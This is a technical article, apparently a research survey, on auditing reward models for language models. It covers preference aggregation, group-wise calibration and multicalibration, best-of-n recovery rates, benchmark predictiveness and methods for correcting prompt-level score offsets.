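The left-hand side is the average number of points that $a$ gets from a rater, its Borda count. If we add one half to both sides, the right-hand side gains the term for comparing $a$ with itself and becomes $F(r(a))$, where $F(t) = \sum_b \sigma(t - r(b))$ is the same increasing function for every response. So a response has a higher score exactly when it has a higher Borda count.

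Suppose a user asks how to take a common painkiller, and 20% of raters take another medicine that makes it dangerous. The candidates are a short answer, the same answer with a warning about the interaction, and a refusal. Each rater always chooses the response that is better for them:

| Response | Value to 80% of raters | Value to 20% of raters | Average value | Borda count | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
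| Short answer | 1 | −4 | 0 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Answer with warning | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The warning has almost no downside for most raters and protects the others from serious harm, so its average value is by far the highest. The reward model still ranks the short answer first because a comparison records which response a rater prefers but not by how much. A loss of 4.9 points therefore counts no more than a gain of 0.1. The short answer would still rank first even if its value to the minority were −400.

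In this example, the answer with the warning has the higher average value if the minority is more than 2% of raters, but it gets the higher fitted score only if the minority is more than a third. Without the refusal, this second threshold would be a half, because with two responses the Borda count is a simple majority vote. The order of two answers can therefore depend on what else raters compared them with.

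The proof assumes that the reward model can give each response any score, and that all pairs appear equally often. Most preference datasets have only one or two comparisons per prompt, so the reward model combines votes across similar prompts, and its ranking of responses may not exactly match a Borda count. Average value is also a debatable standard, because it assumes that one person's gain can be weighed against another's loss. The basic problem doesn't depend on either point, because binary choices contain no direct information about how strongly each group feels.

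Hidden context can show up as a mismatch between the fitted scores and the raters' true preferences. Here the scores imply that 67% of raters prefer the short answer to the one with the warning (the true share is 80%), that 93% prefer the short answer to the refusal (80%), and that 87% prefer the warning to the refusal (100%). Such a mismatch suggests that one score per response can't describe all the raters, but finding it requires several raters and at least three responses per prompt.

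If a dataset records who made each choice, developers can directly measure how well a reward model agrees with each group of raters. Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) audited reward models across nine attributes, including age, gender and ethnicity, in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, and report significant discrepancies between groups. They measured both how well a reward model agrees with particular groups of users and whether it prefers responses associated with particular groups. The first measure compares groups of raters. If the reward model ranks responses differently from one of these groups, optimisation moves the policy away from what the group wants, and filters discard answers that the group would have chosen. The second measure detects response-group bias, which can also affect optimisation and filtering, but is an error only if the responses being compared are equally good.

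### Categories of task

Benchmarks already sort prompts by task, so these categories are the easiest groups to test. RewardBench 2 covers factual accuracy, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several correct answers. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) studied calibration on the first five, where each prompt has one correct response and three incorrect ones. For each reward model, they compared the predicted probability that a response was the best of the four with how often it actually was.

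Thies and colleagues calculated one calibration error per model, pooled across the categories, then checked how closely ranking the models by this error matched ranking them by score in each category. The match was closest for safety and staying on topic, and weakest for mathematics and precise instruction following. They suggest that answers about safety can be good to varying degrees, while one small mistake can make a mathematical answer completely wrong.

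The study shows that good calibration overall is a weaker sign of good performance on mathematics and precise instructions, which makes these categories worth testing separately. It doesn't report calibration error by category, so it doesn't show that reward models are worse calibrated on mathematics. The groups vary between prompts, but the predicted probabilities depend on the score gaps between responses. An error in those gaps could affect both optimisation and selection across prompts.

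The paper's appendix defines the predicted probability as a response's score divided by the sum of the four scores. Bradley-Terry scores should be exponentiated first, so that a constant added to all of a prompt's scores cancels out. With scores of 2, 1, 1 and 1, the correct probability for the first response is 48%, and adding 3 to every score doesn't change it. The appendix's formula gives 40%, which falls to 29% after the addition. If the analysis used the formula as written, the calibration errors partly reflect these arbitrary constants.

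### Choosing the first groups to test

Developers can narrow the list according to how they will use the reward model. For best-of-n or GRPO, they can skip tests of score levels and start with kinds of response that a policy could easily produce more often, such as longer, more heavily formatted or more agreeable ones. They should also check the within-prompt ranking in groups of prompts that are rare in the training data but common among their users. For a filter or a fixed threshold, score levels matter too, and the most important groups are those whose responses compete for the same places.

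Testing combinations of attribute and task is worthwhile because a test of one attribute alone could easily miss a gap within a single task. The gap between dialects was 0.43 points for Yang's algorithm questions, but it would average only 0.06 points across all four kinds of question if they were equally common.

Existing lists of demographic groups can save work, but they need cleaning. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) tested seven reward models with groups defined by age, disability, gender and 31 nationalities. Its list contains "transgender women" twice, once with a capital letter, and "disabled" overlaps with several more specific groups. Treating duplicates as separate groups leaves fewer examples in each, which makes a real error harder to detect.

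Developers can sort prompts and responses into new groups at any time, but they need to plan for groups of raters before they collect ratings. If they don't record who made each choice, they can't find out whose preferences the reward model gets wrong without collecting new ratings.

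## Testing a reward model group by group

An audit compares a reward model's scores with outside judgements, separately for each group that might have a problem. The order of the steps matters, because each one limits what the next can show:

1. Name the decision that the scores will drive, such as best-of-4 or a fixed cut-off.
2. Fix the groups before looking at any results.
3. Obtain labels that don't come from the reward model.
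4. Split the agreement between scores and labels into a between-prompt part and a within-prompt part.
5. Measure the error in each group and each band of scores.
6. Report the uncertainty of every figure.
7. Examine the highest scores separately.

### Choosing samples, groups and labels

What to sample and label depends on how the reward model's scores will be used. For best-of-4, an auditor needs four responses to each prompt, drawn from the language model that developers will use, and labels that show how good each response is. *Poolwise*, by Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, includes a measure for selection from such a pool. For a cut-off that applies to all prompts, the labels must be grades on one scale. To audit agreement with a group of raters, the auditor needs labels from members of that group.

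A second reward model can provide labels at low cost, but it may share the errors of the model being tested. Checkable answers and expert grades are less likely to share those errors, but they cover fewer kinds of prompt.

Fixing the groups in advance guards against false alarms. An auditor who runs 20 independent tests at the usual 5% significance level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, even if the reward model has no real errors. Searching the results for unexpected groups that the model misscores is still worthwhile, as long as the auditor then confirms each one on fresh labels.

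Group membership is sometimes uncertain. A classifier might give a prompt a 60% chance of being in African American Language. The auditor could assign the prompt to its most likely group. Dai, Haghtalab and Zhao (2024), in *Learning With Multi-Group Guarantees For Clusterable Subpopulations*, also consider counting each error towards every group in proportion to the probability of membership, so 60% of this prompt's error would count towards the dialect group. They report that this improves the guarantees for small groups.

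### Agreement between prompts and within prompts

A common check is the correlation between scores and labels over all responses. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, shows why this can mislead. Let $s_{x,i}$ be the score of response $i$ to prompt $x$, and $o_{x,i}$ its outside label. Each is the prompt's average plus a deviation from it:

$$s_{x,i} = \bar{s}_x + \tilde{s}_{x,i}, \qquad o_{x,i} = \bar{o}_x + \tilde{o}_{x,i}.$$

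The within-prompt correlation uses only the deviations:

$$\rho_{\mathrm{within}} = \mathrm{Corr}(\tilde{s}, \tilde{o}).$$

If every prompt has the same number of responses, the global correlation is

$$\rho_{\mathrm{global}} = \rho_{\mathrm{between}}\sqrt{B_s B_o} + \rho_{\mathrm{within}}\sqrt{(1-B_s)(1-B_o)},$$

where $\rho_{\mathrm{between}}$ is the correlation between the prompts' averages, and $B_s$ and $B_o$ are the shares of the variance in scores and labels that lie between prompts. Best-of-n depends only on the deviations. A filter on pooled responses depends on both parts.

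The recovery rate measures the benefit of selection directly:

$$\text{Recovery} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[o_{\text{selected}}] - \mathbb{E}[o_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[o_{\text{best}}] - \mathbb{E}[o_{\text{random}}]}.$$

Recovery is 100% if the highest-scoring response is always the best one, and 0% if choosing by score does no better than choosing at random. It is negative if choosing by score does worse than that. In an example from Landesberg, four responses have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, so a random choice averages about 0.74. Picking the second-best response every time would give a recovery of −27%.

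Tied scores need separate treatment, because a tie leaves the choice to chance. If scores tie on a share $t$ of pairs and agree with the labels on a share $p$ of the rest, tie-aware agreement is

$$p_{\mathrm{eff}} = (1-t)\,p + \frac{t}{2}.$$

### A judge that ranked prompts better than responses

Landesberg applied these measures to GPT-5 as a judge, prompted to score responses from 0 to 100 without special training as a reward model. The benchmark had 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare language models, with four candidate responses to each prompt. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model generated three of the responses, one of them with a different system prompt, and a larger Llama model generated the fourth.

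| Measure | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Global correlation | 0.47 | not reported |
| Within-prompt correlation | 0.27 | 0.23 to 0.30 |
| Agreement on pairs without ties | 67.6% | 66.3% to 68.9% |
| Tie-aware agreement | 55.2% | not reported |
| Best response chosen (25% by chance) | 31.6% | 30.9% to 32.3% |
| Recovery | 21.0% | 18.9% to 23.3% |

The judge captured only about a fifth of the possible gain from best-of-4, despite a global correlation of 0.47. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in its scores and 81% of the variance in the labels. These differences contributed about 0.41 to the global correlation, while differences between responses to the same prompt contributed about 0.06. If the judge couldn't rank responses to the same prompt at all, its global correlation would still be about 0.41.

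Easy candidates can hide the problem further. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad response to each prompt, the global correlation rose to 0.82 and recovery to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at telling the ordinary responses apart.

Part of the loss came from ties. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so 66.5% of pairs tied, compared with 16.1% for the labels. In a separate best-of-2 test on 7,000 pairs, Landesberg showed the judge both responses at once and asked which was better. Compared with scoring the same pairs' responses separately, this reduced ties from 59.8% to 3.9% of pairs and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. The 21.1% baseline is close to the best-of-4 result by coincidence. The test's 500 easy pairs, each with a deliberately bad response, raised overall recovery.

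Judges did worse when they compared all six pairs among four candidates than when they scored each candidate separately. For GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, recovery was 12.3% with comparisons and 26.2% with separate scores. For GPT-5 on 40 prompts, it was 68.6% with comparisons and 79.8% with separate scores. These samples are small, and recovery must depend heavily on the prompts and labels, since GPT-5's was 21.0% on the main benchmark.

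The labels are a weak point of the study. They came with the dataset as numbers between 0 and 1, and Landesberg used them without rebuilding them from human votes. Any bias the labels share with the judge would make the judge look better than it is.

The results on ties may not apply to trained reward models, which output continuous scores and rarely produce exact ties. But the gap between global and within-prompt correlation doesn't depend on ties, and it appeared for all five judges Landesberg compared on 500 prompts. The study measured a single round of selection, so it doesn't show what would happen if someone trained a policy on these scores.

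Within-prompt correlation can't replace recovery either. In Landesberg's additional tests, the within-prompt correlation was about 0.63 on RewardBench 2 and about 0.62 on HelpSteer2, but recovery was 86.7% on RewardBench 2 and 49.5% on HelpSteer2, where each prompt had only two responses. An auditor should therefore measure recovery in each group of prompts, with the number of candidates that developers plan to use.

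### Error in each group and score band

The next step is to find out where the scores are too high or too low. Let $f_i$ be a prediction and $Y_i$ the outcome, either a predicted probability and a rater's choice, or a score and a grade on the same scale. For the $n_{g,b}$ cases in group $g$ and score band $b$, the signed group error is

$$\delta_{g,b} = \frac{1}{n_{g,b}}\sum_{i\in g,b}(f_i - Y_i).$$

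A positive value means that the predictions are too high. Averaging over the bands without the signs gives the group's expected calibration error (ECE):

$$\mathrm{ECE}_g = \sum_b \frac{n_{g,b}}{n_g}\,|\delta_{g,b}|.$$

An auditor should report both, because signed errors in different bands can average zero over the whole group, while the ECE still counts them.

With response groups, the auditor also has to choose the direction of each comparison. To test for a bias towards bullet points, the auditor should define $f$ as the predicted probability that the bulleted answer wins. If $f$ is the probability that the higher-scored answer wins, overscoring bullet points raises $f$ in some pairs and lowers it in others, so the errors can cancel.

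Groups can cancel each other out at every score level. Suppose 80% of the pairs have prompts in English and 20% in Swahili, in every band:

| Predicted chance that raters choose the higher-scored response | Observed in English | Observed in Swahili | Observed in the pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 63% | 48% | 60% |
| 75% | 78% | 63% | 75% |
| 90% | 93% | 78% | 90% |

The pooled calibration curve is perfect, but the predictions are 3 points too low in English and 12 points too high in Swahili. In the lowest Swahili band, raters choose the lower-scored response more than half the time.

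Multicalibration rules out such cancellation by requiring calibration on every group in a large collection at once, including groups that overlap. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) defines the multicalibration error of a predictor $f$ on a collection $G$ as

$$\mathrm{MC} = \max_{g\in G}\sum_v \Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[g(X)\,\mathbf{1}\{f(X)=v\}\,(v-Y)\big]\Big|,$$

where $g(X)$ is 1 for inputs in the group and 0 for others, and the sum runs over the predicted values $v$. For each group, the sum equals the group's share of the inputs times its ECE. In the language example, that is $0.8 \times 0.03 = 0.024$ for English and $0.2 \times 0.12 = 0.024$ for Swahili. A small multicalibration error can therefore conceal a large error in a small group, so the audit should also report each group's own ECE.

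Some definitions, such as the one in *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022), use only the worst combination of group and score band instead of adding up the errors across bands. This points the auditor to a specific error, but it also gives little weight to rare combinations.

### How many labels an audit needs

A standard formula gives the approximate number of independent labels needed to detect an error of size $\delta$:

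$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{2}{\delta^2}.$$

Here $p$ is the true frequency of the outcome, and the last step sets it to one half, the case that needs the most data. The value 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% per test, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real error. An auditor who tests 20 groups in five score bands has 100 cells to check, and can limit the chance of any false alarm among them to 5% by replacing 1.96 with 3.48.

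| Error to detect | Labels for one test | Labels per cell with 100 cells | Random sample for one test of a group with 1% of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 200 | 470 | 20,000 |
| 5 points | 780 | 1,900 | 78,000 |
| 2 points | 4,900 | 12,000 | 490,000 |

If no two cells share labels, finding errors of 10 points in all 100 cells takes about 47,000 labels. Overlapping groups can share labels, but their number grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 59,048 groups, because a group can require, exclude or ignore each attribute. Correcting for so many tests raises the number of labels per group only to about 830 for an error of 10 points. Rarity increases the required sample size more. If the attributes are independent and evenly split, a group that specifies all ten contains about one input in 1,000, so a random sample would need about 850,000 inputs to supply those 830 labels.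 Deliberately sampling rare groups requires far fewer inputs, but the auditor then has to reweight the results when calculating overall figures.

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* proves that learning a multicalibrated predictor with error $\varepsilon$ takes roughly $1/\varepsilon^3$ labels if the number of groups can grow as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. Ordinary calibration takes roughly $1/\varepsilon^2$. Halving the error therefore takes about eight times as many labels for multicalibration, compared with four times as many for ordinary calibration.

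An audit only has to estimate the error of an existing predictor. Okoroafor (2026) proves in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* that about $(d+m)/\varepsilon^2$ labels are enough, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Here $m$ is the number of score values and $d$ measures how complex the collection of groups is. Finding the worst group is harder. Okoroafor's method searches the groups $2^m$ times, or 32 times with five score bands and over a million times with 20. Under a standard assumption about computational hardness, no fast method works for every collection of groups.

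Searching each score band separately for its worst group takes only $2m$ searches, or 10 for five bands. But this approach measures a stricter property, called swap multicalibration, and the known method needs more labels, about $md/\varepsilon^2$. These results suggest using few score bands in a practical audit.

### Reporting the uncertainty

Labels for several responses to one prompt are not independent, so treating them as separate evidence makes the intervals too narrow. Landesberg therefore drew whole prompts at random, with replacement, recalculated every measure 1,000 times, and used the spread of the results as the interval. With labels for only a tenth of the 5,000 prompts, the estimated recovery was 23.2%, with an interval from 17.3% to 29.1%. That interval is wide, but it's enough to establish that the judge was weak.

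ECE also tends to overstate miscalibration in small groups. It ignores the signs of the errors, so random variation raises it even when the predictions are perfect. If the true frequency in every band is 70% and each band has 20 labels, a perfectly calibrated group has an expected ECE of about 8 points. With 2,000 labels per band, the figure falls to about 0.8 points. Ranking groups by raw ECE would therefore place the smallest groups among the worst calibrated. To correct for this, the auditor can simulate outcomes from the reward model's predictions and report how far the observed ECE exceeds the simulated one.

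### The highest scores

With best-of-100, about 63% of the selected responses come from the top 1% of scores for their prompt. Ordinary ECE gives that 1% of responses only 1% of the weight. Definitions of multicalibration often give rare scores little or no weight too. For example, *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* (2023) describes a version that requires calibration only at score levels that are not too rare.

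Auditors can examine the top band without labelling everything below it. To find an error of 10 points there, they could generate and score 20,000 responses, then label only the 200 with the highest scores. If the group of interest makes up 1% of responses and is no more common among the high scores, they would have to generate 2 million responses to get 200 from that group in the top band. How well the reward model is calibrated in this band also affects how large $n$ can safely be in best-of-n.

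Even a careful test of the top band covers only the audit distribution, the inputs on which the auditor tests the reward model. Training can move a policy to responses absent from the audit distribution, so no number of audit labels can certify the reward model's scores on the policy-induced distribution, the responses that the optimised policy produces.

### What standard benchmarks leave out

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) covers part of this procedure well, using 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished requests from real users. On questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, the benchmark score also depends on whether the reward gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the gaps among correct ones. This can reveal arbitrary preferences between equally good answers.

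All the tests in RewardBench 2 compare responses to the same prompt, so a high score is no evidence that a reward model is suitable for applying a fixed cut-off across prompts. The overall score is an average over task categories and doesn't separate users by dialect or raters by background. Modest differences are also hard to detect because the categories are small. For example, the precise instruction following category has 160 prompts, so an accuracy of 40% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way.

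### How well accuracy predicts results after optimisation

An offline test is most useful if it predicts what happens when someone optimises against the reward model. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested this with ten reward models, each trained with a different share of the labels flipped. Each model in turn served as the "golden" model that defined true quality, with the other nine as proxies. For each of the 90 pairs, they optimised a policy against the proxy and measured how much of the gain from optimising against the golden model it achieved.

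Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with best-of-n results and 0.61 with PPO results, but reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. Pooled expected calibration error (ECE) correlated only weakly with these results, at 0.17 and 0.06. The researchers did not test ECE by group.

Simple noise would give a much tighter link. If true reward and error are independent and normal, accuracy determines the shrinkage factor $\lambda$, the share of an apparent gain that is real:

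$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{\lambda}.$$

At 75% accuracy, half the apparent gain is then real, and at 90% accuracy, about 90% of it is. Wen and colleagues found that some of their reward models clearly departed from this curve, which they take as a sign of forms of Goodhart's law other than the regressional one.

Their results by category support testing groups separately for best-of-n. Accuracy on mathematics correlated at 0.61 with best-of-n results on mathematics, while accuracy on the other categories correlated at 0.34 or less. For PPO, accuracy on mathematics correlated at only 0.15 with mathematics results. Wen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of prompt affect one another during training. They also found that the most informative test pairs for PPO had a high-quality chosen response, which is another reason to examine the top of the range.

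The differences between these reward models came from randomly flipped labels. Real reward models have systematic biases towards particular groups, so accuracy may predict their results less well.

Malik and colleagues used existing reward models and ones they trained themselves. Across 113 of them, scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with best-of-16 results on standard tasks. The scores were less reliable for predicting PPO results. In experiments with 17 reward models, those with very low scores tended to produce poor policies, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good ones. Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different model families or stages of training, even for reward models near the top of the benchmark. A developer who picks the highest-scoring reward model for PPO could therefore end up with a worse policy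 than one who trains a reward model from the policy's own starting point.

Newer work suggests that tests predict training results better when they match the intended use. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) reports GRPO experiments with 17 reward models. Accuracy on M-RewardBench, the translated benchmark, explained less than 10% of the variance in the results, while accuracy on CARE, a benchmark of cultural knowledge, explained more than 60%.

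The criterion for a correct judgement also matters. *R-Align* (2026) examines generative reward models, which write a rationale for each judgement. The number of correct verdicts only weakly predicted performance after RLHF. A measure that also checked the rationale predicted it much better, with a correlation of 0.95 when the measure was calculated on the HelpSteer3 benchmark.

The evidence on individual users' preferences is much more limited. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that its benchmark predicted results better than two alternatives, but its Spearman rank correlations were only 0.26 for best-of-n and 0.37 for PPO. All the reported correlations are multiples of 1/35, as they would be if the comparison included only six reward models. With six models, a correlation of 0.37 could easily arise by chance.

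## Correcting scores so that prompts can be compared

If an audit finds that a reward model scores some kinds of prompt too high, developers can correct the scores in two ways. They can remove each prompt's overall level from its scores, so that a score shows only how a response compares with other responses to the same prompt. Or they can train the reward model on data that indicate the right level, such as absolute ratings.

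Write the average score of the responses to prompt $x$ as

$$\bar r(x) = \bar r^*(x) + c(x),$$

where $\bar r^*(x)$ is their average true quality and $c(x)$ is the prompt offset. Removing the level deletes both terms, whereas learning the level aims to keep $\bar r^*(x)$ and shrink $c(x)$. Best-of-n needs neither correction. Removal suits policy training, which needs only the differences between responses to one prompt, while filters and fixed thresholds also need the real differences between prompts.

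### Subtracting the level

Reference centring estimates the level by sampling. Developers draw $m$ responses $z_1,\dots,z_m$ to the prompt from a reference policy, score them, and subtract their mean:

$$r_{\mathrm{cent}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} r(x,z_j).$$

Centring the scores removes the offset without changing how responses to the same prompt are ranked. A centred score measures how much a response improves on the reference policy's usual answer, so it depends on which reference policy the developers choose. If that policy is good at coding and poor at medicine, a coding answer gets a lower centred score than an equally good medical one.

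This correction requires $m$ extra responses per prompt. The estimated mean has a random error of about 0.29 times the standard deviation of the reference scores when $m$ is 12. This error is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it adds a small random offset to their scores.

Contrastive rewards use the same subtraction in policy training. Developers sample baseline responses before training starts, usually from the starting policy, and reward the policy for the difference between its response's score and the baseline's. This baseline takes less compute than GRPO's because developers calculate it only once, but it becomes outdated as the policy improves, until almost every response scores above it.

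Developers can also learn the offset instead of sampling references to estimate it. According to Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, Wang and colleagues did this in *Removing Prompt-Template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), learning a prompt-template offset during RLHF and subtracting it from the reward before policy optimisation. The corrected reward is $r(x,y) - \hat b(x)$, where $\hat b$ is the learned offset.

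A learned offset removes only the part of a prompt's mean score that it can predict. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tried to predict six reward models' mean scores from an embedding of the prompt, and a linear formula explained only 7% to 31% of the variance on new prompts. An offset learned this way would leave much of the variation in place, though a more flexible method might remove more. Hasanaliyev and colleagues' formulas did better, using many more responses per prompt.

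### Replacing a score with its rank

Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, go further and discard everything about a score except its rank. Their calibrated reward is the chance that a response outscores a random response from the reference policy, with ties counting as half:

$$C(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\mathbf{1}\{r(x,y) > r(x,z)\} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}\{r(x,y)=r(x,z)\}\Big].$$

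In practice they estimate it from $K$ reference responses to each prompt.

Suppose ten reference responses score 1, 1.5, 2, 2, 2.5, 2.5, 3, 3, 3.5 and 5, with a mean of 2.6, and a new response scores 4. The table follows this score through both corrections, first as it stands and then with three kinds of error:

| Case | Score | Reference mean | Centred score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 4 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
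| 3 points added to every score | 7 | 5.6 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Every score doubled | 8 | 5.2 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| 36 points added to the new response only | 40 | 2.6 | 37.4 | 1.0 |

Centring removes only the offset. Ranking also removes the scale and limits the benefit of an extreme overscore, because no response can receive more than 1.

If ties are rare, the ranks of the reference policy's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on every prompt, so a single $\beta$ has the same effect on all of them. At a $\beta$ of 0.1, for example, the optimal policy beats the reference policy 90% of the time by the reward model's scores, at a KL divergence of 1.3 nats. Prompts with stretched scores therefore no longer move the policy further than prompts with compressed scores.

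However, ranking also erases real differences in spread. Suppose 90% of the reference responses are in paragraphs and score 3.00, and 10% are in bullet points and score 3.01. Their ranks are 0.45 and 0.95, so a gap of 0.01 becomes a gap of 0.5. At a $\beta$ of 0.1, optimising the raw scores would multiply the odds of bullet points by 1.1, while optimising the ranks would multiply them by about 150. Small response-group biases therefore become large ones, as they do when GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

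Balashankar and colleagues then transform each answer's rank, $C$, to suit how developers will use the finished policy. For ordinary sampling, they train on $C$ itself. For best-of-4 sampling, they use $e^{10C}$, which concentrates the reward on the highest ranks because best-of-4 will discard most weak answers anyway. They use $-e^{-10C}$, which mainly penalises the lowest ranks, to defend against attackers who sample repeatedly until they get a harmful answer.

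#### Accuracy and cost

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the estimated rank of every possible response to a prompt is within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2K}}$$

of its true value. With 100 reference responses and $\delta = 0.05$, this limit is 0.14. With ten responses it is 0.43. The typical error for a single response is smaller, about 0.03 for a true rank of 0.9 and 100 references.

Balashankar and colleagues used 100 references per prompt and estimated that ranking took about 29% of total training time. That figure depends on a long training run, equivalent to 80 passes over the prompts. They assume that a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, so training takes the equivalent of 240 forward passes per prompt, and the references add 100. With only eight passes over the prompts, the references would account for 81% of the total.

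#### Results

To test whether scores need this correction, Balashankar and colleagues took ten random prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness dataset, scored 100 reference responses to each, and plotted the scores against their ranks. On most prompts the points departed clearly from the straight line that evenly spread scores would give, by an amount that varied from prompt to prompt. The researchers call this miscalibration, but even a reward model with perfect absolute scores could produce it, because true quality need not be evenly spread. The plot does show that score distributions have different shapes on different prompts, which is a reason to expect one $\beta$ to act unevenly.

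They then trained policies on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues and on summaries of Reddit posts. Policies trained with ranks as the reward had a better trade-off between win rate and KL divergence than several established methods on the two dialogue tasks, and a similar one on summaries. With the transformation for best-of-4, win rates under that procedure were up to 3% higher than the best alternative on helpfulness and up to 8% higher on summaries. A simplified version of GRPO with 100 samples per prompt did about as well as ranking under ordinary sampling but worse under best-of-4.

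These results support removing the level in policy training, with two reservations. First, ranking removes offset, scale and shape together, so the gains can't be attributed to removing the offset alone. Second, success was measured by win rate, as judged by a larger reward model that agreed with human preference labels 76% to 78% of the time. A win rate compares answers to the same prompt, so it could not show any harm from losing the level.

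Balashankar and colleagues also report that calibration protects against misleading cues. They added "Sure" to the start of preferred responses in the helpfulness training data and to the start of rejected responses in the test data. Calibrated reward models stayed more accurate than uncalibrated ones. This is puzzling, because they prove that calibration never reverses the order of two responses to the same prompt. The improvement presumably comes from another part of their procedure.

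### Learning the level from ratings

The most direct way to learn the level is to ask raters to grade each response on a fixed scale and train the reward model to predict the grades. Suppose a prompt has $n$ responses with scores $r_i$, ratings $h_i$ and errors $e_i = r_i - h_i$. The average squared error splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(e_i-\bar e)^2 + (\bar r - \bar h)^2.$$

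The sum on the right-hand side measures errors in the differences between responses, and $(\bar r - \bar h)^2$ measures the error in the level. If two answers have ratings of 3 and 1 but scores of 5 and 3, the difference between them is correct and the whole error of 4 is in the level. The Bradley-Terry loss has no term for the level, so it would not penalise these scores for being two points too high.

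But absolute ratings are noisy. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimate that in HelpSteer2, a public dataset of responses rated for helpfulness, the average of three raters has a reliability of 0.73, where 1 means no noise. One of their estimates for a single rater is 0.48.

### Comparing responses to different prompts

Comparisons can also provide information about the level if they link different prompts. A rater sees response $y_1$ to prompt $x_1$ and response $y_2$ to prompt $x_2$ and decides which is the better answer to its own prompt. The Bradley-Terry probability becomes

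$$p = \sigma\big(r(x_1,y_1)-r(x_2,y_2)\big).$$

Adding $c(x)$ to the scores now changes their difference by $c(x_1)-c(x_2)$, so a wrong offset raises the loss. Once comparisons connect all the prompts, only one constant for the whole dataset remains arbitrary.

Sun and Shen argue that comparing answers to different prompts also produces more accurate labels. Two answers from one language model to the same prompt are often about equally good, so raters struggle to tell them apart. Answers to different prompts tend to differ more. Suppose true rewards within each prompt and average rewards across prompts are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and raters follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Raters would then pick the better response in about 72.5% of pairs from the same prompt and 77.8% of pairs from different prompts. Sun and Shen prove that cross-prompt labels are more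 accurate for a broad class of distributions, assuming that accuracy rises with the gap in quality at a diminishing rate.

In their experiments, reward models trained on 40,000 cross-prompt comparisons produced better best-of-500 results than those trained on comparisons within prompts. The advantage was largest when the two responses to each prompt were of similar quality, where training within prompts often failed to produce a useful reward model. When the researchers paired the best and worst of ten responses to each prompt, the advantage mostly disappeared. Randomly chosen pairs had quality gaps close to those of the similar pairs, which suggests that the problem is common in practice.

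This is encouraging evidence about ranking, but not about levels. Best-of-500 compares answers to the same prompt, so it doesn't depend on the level, and the experiments did not test selection across prompts. All the labels came from an existing reward model, whereas people may find it much harder to decide whether a recipe is better than an explanation of a tax rule, and might favour the answer to the more interesting question. The proof rules this out by assuming that accuracy depends only on the size of the gap.

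### Learning from users' satisfaction

Users' follow-up messages are a cheaper source of absolute labels. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) extracted such labels from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with language models. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, about 82% contained no clear feedback, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. The researchers used a language model to classify the messages by satisfaction, counted engaged follow-up questions as positive, and discarded messages that remained unclear. This left 186,000 responses with labels from 1 (explicit rejection) to 4 (explicit satisfaction).

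The reward model predicts the probability that the label $\ell$ exceeds each of the first three levels. Its score is the expected label:

$$R(x,y) = 1 + \sum_{k=1}^{3}\Pr(\ell > k \mid x,y).$$

If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 2.6. Each label concerns a single response, so the level comes directly from the data. Peng and colleagues report that, across different conversations, these scores predicted whether users were satisfied significantly better than conventional reward models' scores did.

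Users' satisfaction with a response doesn't always match its quality, and the mismatch can affect whole groups of inputs. For example, users often complain when a language model rightly refuses a request. Peng and colleagues had a language model look for such complaints, which led them to correct 572 labels, about 0.3% of the dataset. The corrections raised the accuracy of their 4-billion-parameter reward model from 28.5% to 90.4% on test pairs where refusing was right, but lowered it from 97.0% to 72.0% on pairs where a harmless request deserved a helpful answer. These few corrections therefore strongly affected how the reward model scored refusals in general, whether or not refusing was right.

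### Does learning the level improve selection?

Landesberg's recovery rate measures selection within a prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's protocol, Poolwise, measures selection across prompts. It takes a pool of $N$ scored responses with outside quality labels $u_i$, keeps the $K$ highest-scoring ones as a set $S$, and reports their mean quality:

$$U = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i\in S} u_i.$$

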